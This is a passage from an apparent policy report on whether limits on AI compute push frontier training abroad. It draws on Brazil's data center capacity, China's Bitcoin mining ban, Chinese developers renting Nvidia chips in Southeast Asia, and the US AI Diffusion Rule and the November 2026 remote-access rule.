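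The region also has little data center capacity by the standards of frontier training. Brazil had 706 megawatts in August 2026, about half of Latin America's total, according to S&P Global's *Brazil leads Latin America in data center growth on renewable energy* (2026). Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic alone has more capacity than Brazil. At a typical frontier site's cost per megawatt, Microsoft's $2.7 billion would buy about 93 megawatts. Google is spending $850 million on a data center in Uruguay, according to Americas Quarterly's *Latin America's Data Center Gold Rush*. That would buy about 29 megawatts at the same cost.

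Brazil could still attract more foreign work. Electricity there costs less than half as much as in the United States, and wind and solar farms have produced a surplus. In September 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed a law cutting taxes on data center equipment, which high import taxes had made expensive. The city of Fortaleza is specifically seeking to process data from overseas. But large sites will need new transmission lines, as Barrera concedes, and Brazilian officials disagree about whether electricity bills will rise.

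Signs that American limits were sending training to Brazil would include large sites there with few Brazilian customers, built by companies that had lost a site in the United States. Brazil's capacity grew by 106 megawatts between December 2025 and August 2026. Even if all of that growth had come from the United States, it would replace less than half of the capacity of the campus that Apex turned away.

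### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Computing capacity moved much faster after China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021. Miners run machines that make trillions of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find an answer earns new coins. The machines' combined guessing speed, called the hash rate, measures the network's computing power, so researchers can track the effects of a national ban almost month by month.

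The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's hash rate from the internet addresses of machines that connect to mining pools. China's share was about three-quarters in September 2019 and 44% in May 2021, when the government announced a crackdown. Its measured share fell to zero by July. The American share rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%.

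The world total fell by about half between mid-May and early July and returned to its old level by around December. Some Chinese machines sat idle while their owners looked for places to plug them in, as AI chips might after a sudden construction ban. The recovery doesn't imply a leakage rate of 100%, because the network had been growing and would probably have been larger by December without the ban. Part of the recovery also came from new machines that had never been in China.

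China's measured share then jumped back to 22% in September 2021. That much equipment could hardly have returned in a month. The Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had stayed in China and temporarily hidden their location by routing their connections through other countries. The first figures therefore exaggerated how much mining had left. Some mining continued in China for years despite the ban, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that the country's share had recovered to about 14% of the world total.

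Cryptocurrency miners moved quickly to Kazakhstan, but within months the country was running out of electricity, and in January 2022 its grid operator cut them off. Anyone moving a large AI cluster to a small power grid runs the same risk of losing supply.

Mining machines are far easier to move than AI clusters. Each one works alone and needs only electricity and a modest internet connection, so a miner can put a few hundred of them in a shipping container beside a power plant. If the power fails for an hour, the miner loses only an hour's income. Training chips need fast links to one another, and the newest generations usually need liquid cooling. Miners didn't need American export licenses for their machines. An AI site of several hundred megawatts also couldn't stay hidden the way China's remaining miners did.

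China also banned the use of machines that miners already owned. Miners could ship the machines abroad, sell them or leave them unused, so they had a strong reason to move immediately. A construction pause leaves working data centers running and affects only chips that companies haven't installed yet.

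## Did US chip controls move Chinese AI training abroad?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, making the best chips increasingly hard for developers there to get. The shortage has worked much like a domestic limit on compute, because even a developer with plenty of money can't buy enough good chips in China. Several leading Chinese companies have since trained models in other countries. Their experience is more direct evidence about frontier training than Singapore's pause, which at first displaced mostly ordinary cloud computing, or China's ban on Bitcoin mining.

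### How the shortage developed

The first controls covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 and H100 in China, so it designed the A800 and H800, which computed at roughly the same speed but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of these in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI's sales data. The first round of controls therefore did fairly little to hold back Chinese developers.

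In October 2023 the United States closed that gap by dropping the connection threshold and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800, and an H100 scores nearly 16,000. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's score, but has a lot of fast memory, which suits inference. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted that chip too in April 2025. Together, those H20s could do about as much arithmetic as 224,000 H100s.

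Chinese companies steadily increased their training overseas after April 2025, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times article published that year in The Irish Times. The article reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

The H20 is a weak training chip, so losing it should have hurt inference more than training. But a company that runs short of chips for serving users may take some from training, and then need to train elsewhere. Overseas clusters were also improving. Nvidia shipped its new Blackwell chips in large quantities throughout 2025, and one of them, the B200, does about as much arithmetic as 17 H20s. Developers would have had a growing reason to train abroad even without the April restriction.

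Chinese companies had also started moving before April 2025. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (April 3, 2025) described them as already rushing to build in Malaysia, for cheap energy as well as chips. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, reports that a company backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital opened a Malaysian facility for ByteDance in 2022. The H20 restriction probably sped up the move rather than starting it.

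### Why Chinese developers could rent what they couldn't buy

Since October 2023, US rules have generally required companies headquartered in China to get a license to buy the most advanced chips, even for a data center in Malaysia. But the rules didn't cover customers who only rented the chips.

In the usual arrangement, a cloud company with no Chinese parent buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a country where it may legally receive them, and leases them to a Chinese developer. The developer's engineers send their code and data, run the training remotely, and download the finished weights. The chips stay outside China and never belong to a Chinese company.

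Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to Asia Times's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), treats the trip as evasion of the controls, but the Journal found no apparent violation of any law.

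Renting can still be illegal. Companies on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, need a license to rent controlled chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the risks of using Southeast Asian compute. A tenant also breaks the law if it hides its identity behind a shell company or ships the chips to China.

Chinese companies could even rent chips inside the United States. ByteDance rented them from Oracle, according to reporting by The Information cited in TweakTown's *Loophole*. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that a sale to a data center on American soil isn't an export, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls, had little power over who used the chips there. BIS could have attached conditions to chip licenses for foreign data centers but chose not to. Tan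 thinks Chinese companies mostly prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

Data center insiders quoted by Wallstreetcn say many Chinese AI companies now train models abroad and run them at home. Running them can be done on weaker chips, increasingly Chinese ones. Some training still has to happen in China because the big technology companies are not allowed to send private data abroad. For example, a developer customizing a model with a Chinese bank's customer records has to do that work in China.

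Renting also has practical drawbacks. Tom's Hardware notes that tenants may have to share capacity and depend on someone else's construction schedule. Even so, Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new Southeast Asian compute on contracts of five to seven years.

### How large are the known clusters?

The smallest of the best-documented clusters is in an Indonesian data center, where the Shanghai startup INF Tech has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200 chips run by a cloud company in Japan. Tan reports both cases.

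ByteDance's plan is larger. It was working with Aolani Cloud to deploy 36,000 B200 chips, worth about $2.5 billion, in Malaysia, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The word "deploys" in the headline is premature, because Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware.

A frontier training run in 2026 could need more chips than any of these. Grok 4's run used about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI finds that compute for frontier training is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, an equally long run would have needed about 500,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026. The table counts each B200 or other Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

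| Tenant and location | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Grok 4's cluster | Share of a 2026 cluster on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 | 6% | 1% |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | 38% | 8% |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 90,000 | 90% | 18% |

Tan concludes that INF Tech's cluster could fine-tune, or adjust, an existing frontier model but is orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That is right for the largest American models, but Chinese developers appear to train strong models with far fewer chips. In a November 2026 technical study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs estimates that training Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Wallstreetcn reports that Kimi K3 came close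 to the leading American models in several evaluations.

The estimate rests on a standard formula:

chips = 6 × N × D ÷ (s × 0.35 × t)

N is the number of the model's parameters (adjustable internal numbers) active at one time, D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, s is a chip's top speed in operations per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. The 0.35 is the assumed fraction of top speed that chips achieve. For DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, the formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and the model's developer reported using 2,048. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain, with a full range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. It also covers only the final run and leaves out earlier experiments, which can use a great deal of compute.

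So a cluster like INF Tech's could have handled the final training of one of China's best models, and Tencent's could have handled several at once. Renting abroad is therefore practical for Chinese developers, though it is hard for the largest American training runs.

### How much do Chinese companies rent in total?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, out of a total supply of 2.8 million. If so, more than a third of their compute was rented. For comparison, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate of rented compute ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million and depends partly on a guess about how many deals remain undiscovered. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, reached nearly the same total supply but couldn't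 show how much was rented.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million. The top figure includes everything that might be available to rent worldwide, so it is an upper limit rather than a plausible estimate. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of the range.

None of these figures measures training alone. Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented compute for large training runs, because of network delays. Those delays hardly matter if a run fits on one site, even one far from the engineers, but they matter more if the rented chips are scattered across many small sites.

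Alibaba's share may be large. Its main supplier abroad appears to be Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. *MegaSpeed*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, identifies Alibaba as the company's primary customer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's parent company proved to be Chinese, the headquarters test would have applied to its purchases.

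### Beijing's pressure to use Chinese chips

China's government gave developers a second reason to train abroad by pressing them to use domestic chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow exports of the H200, a better training chip than the H20. Chinese authorities responded by asking major technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) had already described the government as forcing AI companies to use domestic chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%.

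Chinese chips can't yet make up for the shortfall. They are a generation or two behind Nvidia's and on back order for months, according to a source cited by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its capacity is about 77,000 H100-equivalents, less than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have.

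Beijing's pressure to use domestic chips applies to what companies install in China. A developer can run its finished models on Huawei chips at home, which helps satisfy the government, and rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia for training. Some training would therefore probably stay overseas even if Washington lifted its controls. The two governments' effects are hard to separate, because Beijing's support for domestic chips is partly a response to American restrictions. Beijing now seems to be a major obstacle to H200 sales in China, though the American licenses also reportedly cap each customer at 75,000 chips. Washington still prohibits the sale of Blackwell chips to China.

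### DeepSeek stayed in China

The Irish Times reported one exception to the move abroad. DeepSeek, the developer of several low-cost models, was training in China in 2025 on a large stock of Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans. Huawei had also stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help develop Chinese chips for AI training. DeepSeek's case suggests that a developer with enough chips when a limit begins can keep training at home, at least for a while.

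The stockpile can't explain DeepSeek's newer models. Unemployment Labs found that both versions of DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, match Blackwell hardware. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips only at the end of 2024 and has never had permission to sell them in China. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of Blackwells smuggled into China from Southeast Asian data centers. If that report is right, DeepSeek avoided moving its training abroad by having chips smuggled in.

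Smuggling is a major alternative to renting chips overseas. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Without those chips, Chinese companies would probably have rented more.

### How strong is the evidence?

The claim that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Southeast Asia rests on two unnamed people cited in a Financial Times report. Many later articles, including those by Asia Times and TechSpot, rely on the same report, so they don't confirm the claim independently. Neither company responded to the newspaper's questions. A Singapore data center operator told the newspaper that coming to the region was "an obvious choice", but operators have a financial interest in promoting that view.

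Unemployment Labs used models' finished weights to infer which chips their developers had used. A developer starts training by filling a model with random numbers, and the exact pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of that pattern remain in the finished weights. The researchers searched for the combination of hardware and starting values that would reproduce the pattern, and they correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed them. Six recent models from four Chinese developers matched Blackwell chips.

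This is strong evidence about which chips created the models' starting values and good evidence about which chips trained them, but it can't show where the chips were. For Kimi K3, White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used Blackwell servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu reported for Reuters. Three people familiar with the matter also said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells, according to OODA Loop. Moonshot's use of Blackwells is well supported, but the Thai location depends on Kratsios's statement. BIS opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to American chips in July 2026, Schwartz reports.

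The newest Alibaba and Tencent models that Unemployment Labs could analyze are consistent with training on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. The method can't distinguish the H800, which Chinese companies could once buy legally, from the H100 or H200. Alibaba could have trained its models in China on old chips or in Malaysia on better ones, so the result neither supports nor undermines the report about Alibaba.

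Nobody publishes a count of training runs by country. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would answer. Data center construction is a poor substitute, because it was growing in Southeast Asia for other reasons. In East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes 70% of demand from the largest cloud companies to Western providers and 30% to Chinese ones. Some customers were also leaving Hong Kong, partly because American security concerns had led companies to route new undersea cables elsewhere. According to Faisal, the New York Times found that at least 29 of 85 large data centers in four Southeast Asian countries had Chinese customers or were built by partly Chinese-owned companies. That count includes sites that may do no training.

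In November 2026, Chinese companies hurried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would restrict remote access, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). This suggests that they could not easily get equivalent chips at home.

The evidence makes it very likely that the controls moved some frontier training out of China. The amount moved and the leakage rate are unknown, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

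### Would the same thing happen elsewhere?

Chinese developers moved training abroad but kept their engineers, headquarters and most of their inference in China. If a government limits compute only within its borders, some developers will probably move their training abroad too, provided they can find chips to rent there.

But China was short of high-end chips, while a construction limit in the United States would cause a shortage of data centers. China's data centers have room to spare. On average they were about 71% full in June 2026, according to official figures in Wallstreetcn. An American developer facing a construction limit could still buy chips but would have nowhere at home to install them. It would need large buildings with power abroad, which take longer to arrange than a lease on a few thousand chips. It would also gain less by moving, because it would find the same chips it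 already uses, while a Chinese developer in Malaysia gets much better chips than it can legally buy at home.

The two cases also differ in who has authority over the developers. The US government restricted chips bound for China but had no direct authority over Alibaba's training decisions, and the Chinese government had little reason to stop Chinese companies from getting around US rules. If the United States limited compute at home, it would have authority over both the developers and the chips, so it could close the overseas route that it left open to Chinese companies for years.

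A country that doesn't make the chip rules would have less power to stop training from moving abroad. If Britain or France limited compute at home, its developers could rent American chips in a neighboring country, and the government couldn't use chip licenses to stop them. It would have to regulate the developers directly.

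## What happened when the overseas route was restricted too?

The United States has written two rules about where American AI chips may run abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the computing power that most countries could import and limited how much capacity American cloud companies could place there. The government dropped that rule and issued a different one in November 2026, aimed mainly at the overseas leases that Chinese companies had been using to train models.

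### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked

The Biden administration wanted the most advanced AI work to stay in the United States and a group of close allies. In its announcement of the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House called it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology."

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Eighteen allies and chip-making economies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import advanced chips without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect the United States to refuse a license. Nearly all other countries, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, were in the middle tier.

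Each middle-tier country could import a total of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. That is about 3% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Small orders of up to 1,699 H100-equivalents didn't count toward the cap, and local companies that met strict security requirements could apply for up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. The government set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), so a cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed only about 22,000 of the more powerful B200s.

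American cloud companies could get a general authorization to build abroad if they kept at least 50% of their AI compute in the United States, at least 75% in the United States and first-tier countries combined, and no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore have had up to 500,000 abroad, but no more than 250,000 in middle-tier countries and 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. This left a lot of room for offshoring, as long as most of it went to allies.

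The rule also set a threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, about ten times the compute used to train models like GPT-4. Sending the weights of a model above that threshold abroad would generally have required a license, unless the developer had published them. According to CSIS, the aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind.

Most American companies would have met the percentage limits easily at first. CSIS cites industry data showing that over half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and over three-quarters in first-tier countries. Oracle was an exception, because its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have broken the 7% limit. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most from the rule and Australia to gain much of the displaced business.

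### Why Washington dropped it

On May 13, 2025, two days before the AI diffusion rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS objected to the burden on industry, said the rule "stifled American innovation", and pointed to tensions with countries that resented their second-tier status. Companies and foreign governments had also protested. CSIS had thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep the rule and expand it.

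Since the US government never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether it would have kept frontier training at home. Dropping the rule also meant dropping its measures against remote access through the cloud. The government didn't replace those for 18 months, and in that time Chinese companies stepped up their training overseas.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Renting chips to Chinese customers was legal because of how BIS had interpreted its regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to export controls.

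The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could require a license for remote access itself. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it then needed the Senate's approval. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that in November lawmakers were pushing to add several export control measures to the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so it often carries measures that would stall on their own.

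BIS's November rule does not depend on the new law, because it regulates the chips rather than the rental. A supplier now needs a license to send chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The new law would probably give such controls a stronger legal basis, because BIS could then regulate the rental directly.

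### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It has two main parts. One covers data centers anywhere outside the United States that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The parent company's headquarters determines coverage, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The license requirement applies above 12 million TPP, and BIS decides applications case by case.

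A data center that starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies after its chips arrive needs a license at that point. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." That penalty is serious for an operator that needs new American chips every year or two, but less so for one that could keep operating with the chips it has.

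The license requirement for data centers doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since recommendations are central to TikTok. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok infrastructure project this year. How much of the project needs a license may depend on what its servers are used for.

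The other part requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. The requirement applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

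The two rules therefore treat American companies differently. The Diffusion Rule would have let an American cloud company put only 7% of its compute in Malaysia. The November rule sets no such limit, though the company's local competitors have to apply for licenses. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, but it doesn't discourage American companies from training there.

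### What 12 million TPP means in chips

CSIS gives a speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, a figure that fits the B200 at 16 bits. An H100 reaches about 989 trillion at the same bit length. Multiplying speed by bit length gives each chip's TPP:

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

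At eight chips per server, the threshold is about 42 servers of B200s or 95 of H100s. At the price implied by ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, 333 B200s would cost about $23 million. The best-known Chinese leases are all far above the threshold. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is about seven times the threshold, Tencent's in Japan is 45 times, and ByteDance's planned cluster is 108 times.

The threshold is also low compared with what it takes to train a strong model. Based on Unemployment Labs' estimate of the final training run for Kimi K3, that run would take one to just over two years on 333 B200s. The model would be badly out of date by then.

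Splitting a large training run across several sites, with 333 rented chips at each, wouldn't avoid the restriction, because BIS adds together the chips at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together would almost certainly fit that description.

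### The first weeks

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays the report and notes that the halt may or may not be temporary. An industry insider told Yicai that it was temporary. It is also unclear whether the halt affects American-owned data centers, which the rule exempts.

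Some of the disruption came from confusion about the rule. One executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for a license, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though BIS has to run the licensing.

On November 24 the United States also added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company that appears to be Alibaba's main overseas supplier. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had operators told not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies.

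Lenders reacted within days. Banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) has the most detail, though it doesn't say where its figures come from:

| Borrower | Loan | Expected or current Chinese customer | What happened |
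|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Banks delayed sharing out the loan among lenders |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | At least one bank declined it |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |

The reports may overlap, since Bridge's Malaysian sites also serve ByteDance. Many lenders now want to see an American export license before they release money for chips. The banks are in effect helping to enforce the rule, and they started well before the 90-day deadline.

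Data centers depend more on loans in Southeast Asia than in the United States because landlords, who lease out space and borrow mainly from banks, own more of the capacity there. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) finds that companies building for their own use account for 48% of American capacity but only 16% of Southeast Asia's, with landlords owning the rest. If a landlord's main tenant might have to leave, the bank can't be sure the loan will be repaid.

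### How much capacity depends on Chinese customers?

Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data center capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand it is over 45%.

Two other counts are close to the lower estimate. McKinsey puts Chinese providers' share of demand from the largest cloud companies at 30%, and the New York Times's count is 29 of 85 large data centers, or 34%. These counts measure different things, so the agreement may be partly luck, but about a third is a reasonable working figure. It probably overstates what the rule puts at risk, because it includes ordinary cloud services and recommender systems.

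China could lose a considerable share of its computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Garcia Herrero cites, estimates that rented foreign capacity makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the overseas demand is for Southeast Asian sites, so the region would account for about 15% of China's total. ChinaTalk's higher estimate of rented compute would put the region's share nearer a quarter.

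### Who lost money?

By early December the reported damage was mostly delays. Garcia Herrero thinks data center owners with Chinese ties have the most to lose, because their main tenants need licenses and the American exemption doesn't cover them. The two largest China-linked operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators.

American investors could also lose money. U.S. private equity firms own four of the ten biggest operators, and all four were considering sales when the rule came out. Buyers will now probably offer less for sites that depend on Chinese tenants.

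Southeast Asian banks have provided 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated data center loans since 2023, European banks 19%, and Chinese banks 12%. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion of lending by Southeast Asian and Chinese banks to projects that earn over 80% of their revenue from China-linked business, but data are scarce. Chinese banks may face more risk through their loans to the data centers' tenants. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan that was reportedly meant for data centers in the region.

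Malaysia has a large stake in the industry. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. Nvidia, by contrast, may lose little, because demand for its chips exceeds supply and it can probably sell the held servers elsewhere.

### Where the displaced work could go

Moving to another foreign country helps Chinese companies less than it did before, because the license requirement for serving them applies worldwide. Shifting a large lease from Malaysia to Japan or Finland doesn't avoid it. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland may be covered too.

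The rule covers only overseas data centers, so Chinese companies could still try to rent in the United States, as ByteDance did from Oracle. There is no sign yet that they have moved work to American sites because of the rule.

Some training could return to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case, while keeping a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy the H200, which limits this option.

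Beijing would prefer that developers switch to Chinese chips. A senior industry insider told Yicai that China would build new computing centers with domestic servers next year even if that meant slower progress and lower returns. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below the H100. By that measure, a developer needs 2.2 to 4 of them to replace one H100, and ByteDance would need roughly 200,000 to 360,000 to match its planned Malaysian cluster. China can't quickly make enough chips for every displaced developer, because AI chip designers share SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity with phone and car companies. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

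Data centers in Southeast Asia could also install Chinese chips, as the data center specialist Chen Jingwei suggested to Yicai. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could violate American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment. An operator that used them would be taking a serious risk if it hoped to buy from Nvidia again.

A Chinese company can still rent several hundred chips at a smaller site without triggering the data center license. That is enough to serve a moderate number of users, adjust an existing model or run small experiments. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate from their other computing. This suggests some operators will reorganize to stay under the threshold, though none has reported doing so.

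Operators may cancel projects. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous opinion, and much of this capacity may have been doubtful anyway. The same source said operators signed up early for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, even though they risked a penalty if they never used it. Malaysia's data centers have a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts on paper, about 21 times what Johor, the main hub, had running in mid-2026.

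New tenants could also take over the space. American cloud companies are the obvious candidates because they can still bring in chips without a license. If they did, the world's supply of compute would barely change, but Chinese developers would have less of it. An AI chip industry insider quoted by Yicai doubts that local demand could fill the gap if Chinese customers left. The best early evidence will come from some of the figures Garcia Herrero recommends watching, such as Malaysia's server imports, canceled leases, license approvals for Chinese tenants and chip rental prices.

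### The case for and against

The old rules were hard to defend because they restricted sales of advanced chips but not rentals. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that they needed a license to sell such chips to Chinese companies' sites abroad, as Tolomia (2026) reported, yet the same companies could legally rent those chips in the building next door. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as treating the two kinds of access consistently. It also argues that large clusters can train models for weapons development and cyberattacks. If rented chips make up a quarter or more of China's compute, controls that ignored them would leave that share unrestricted.

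Critics can reply that each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to Chinese chips, which would reduce Washington's influence over them. CSIS made a similar argument about the Diffusion Rule, expecting countries to accept American conditions only while the alternatives remained much worse and complying was less burdensome than switching. But Beijing was already pressing companies to use domestic chips before November, so the November rule probably speeds up a change already under way.

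Enforcement will be difficult. BIS has to rely on suppliers and data center operators to identify their customers' ultimate owners, in countries where it has few staff and needs the local government's help. Megaspeed had been importing Nvidia hardware since 2022, but the United States didn't blacklist it until November 2026. Closing a legal route also makes smuggling more profitable. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's positions on the legality of earlier leases contestable, so companies may fight parts of the rule in court.

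The diplomatic burden falls mainly on countries that Washington is trying to win over. The government dropped the Diffusion Rule partly because it offended partners, and the new rule singles out five countries by name. Any country that tolerates evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. CSIS warned in 2025 that countries treated this way might develop their own chips or build on China's openly published models. Malaysia has so far cooperated instead, promising not to let anyone use the country to get around the controls.

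China may be able to bargain for changes to the rule. Its trade truce with the United States runs out on January 10, 2027, and Garcia Herrero thinks the talks before then will determine what happens to the rule. China has strong leverage in those talks because it dominates the supply of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

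## Would limits in the United States push American developers abroad?

The chip rule of November 2026 exempts American-owned data centers in Southeast Asia, so a developer facing a limit at home could still ship chips there. No American limit has yet been strong enough to show how many developers would move abroad. The nearest evidence is what they already have overseas, and their largest announced projects there are in the Persian Gulf.

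### What American developers have in the Gulf

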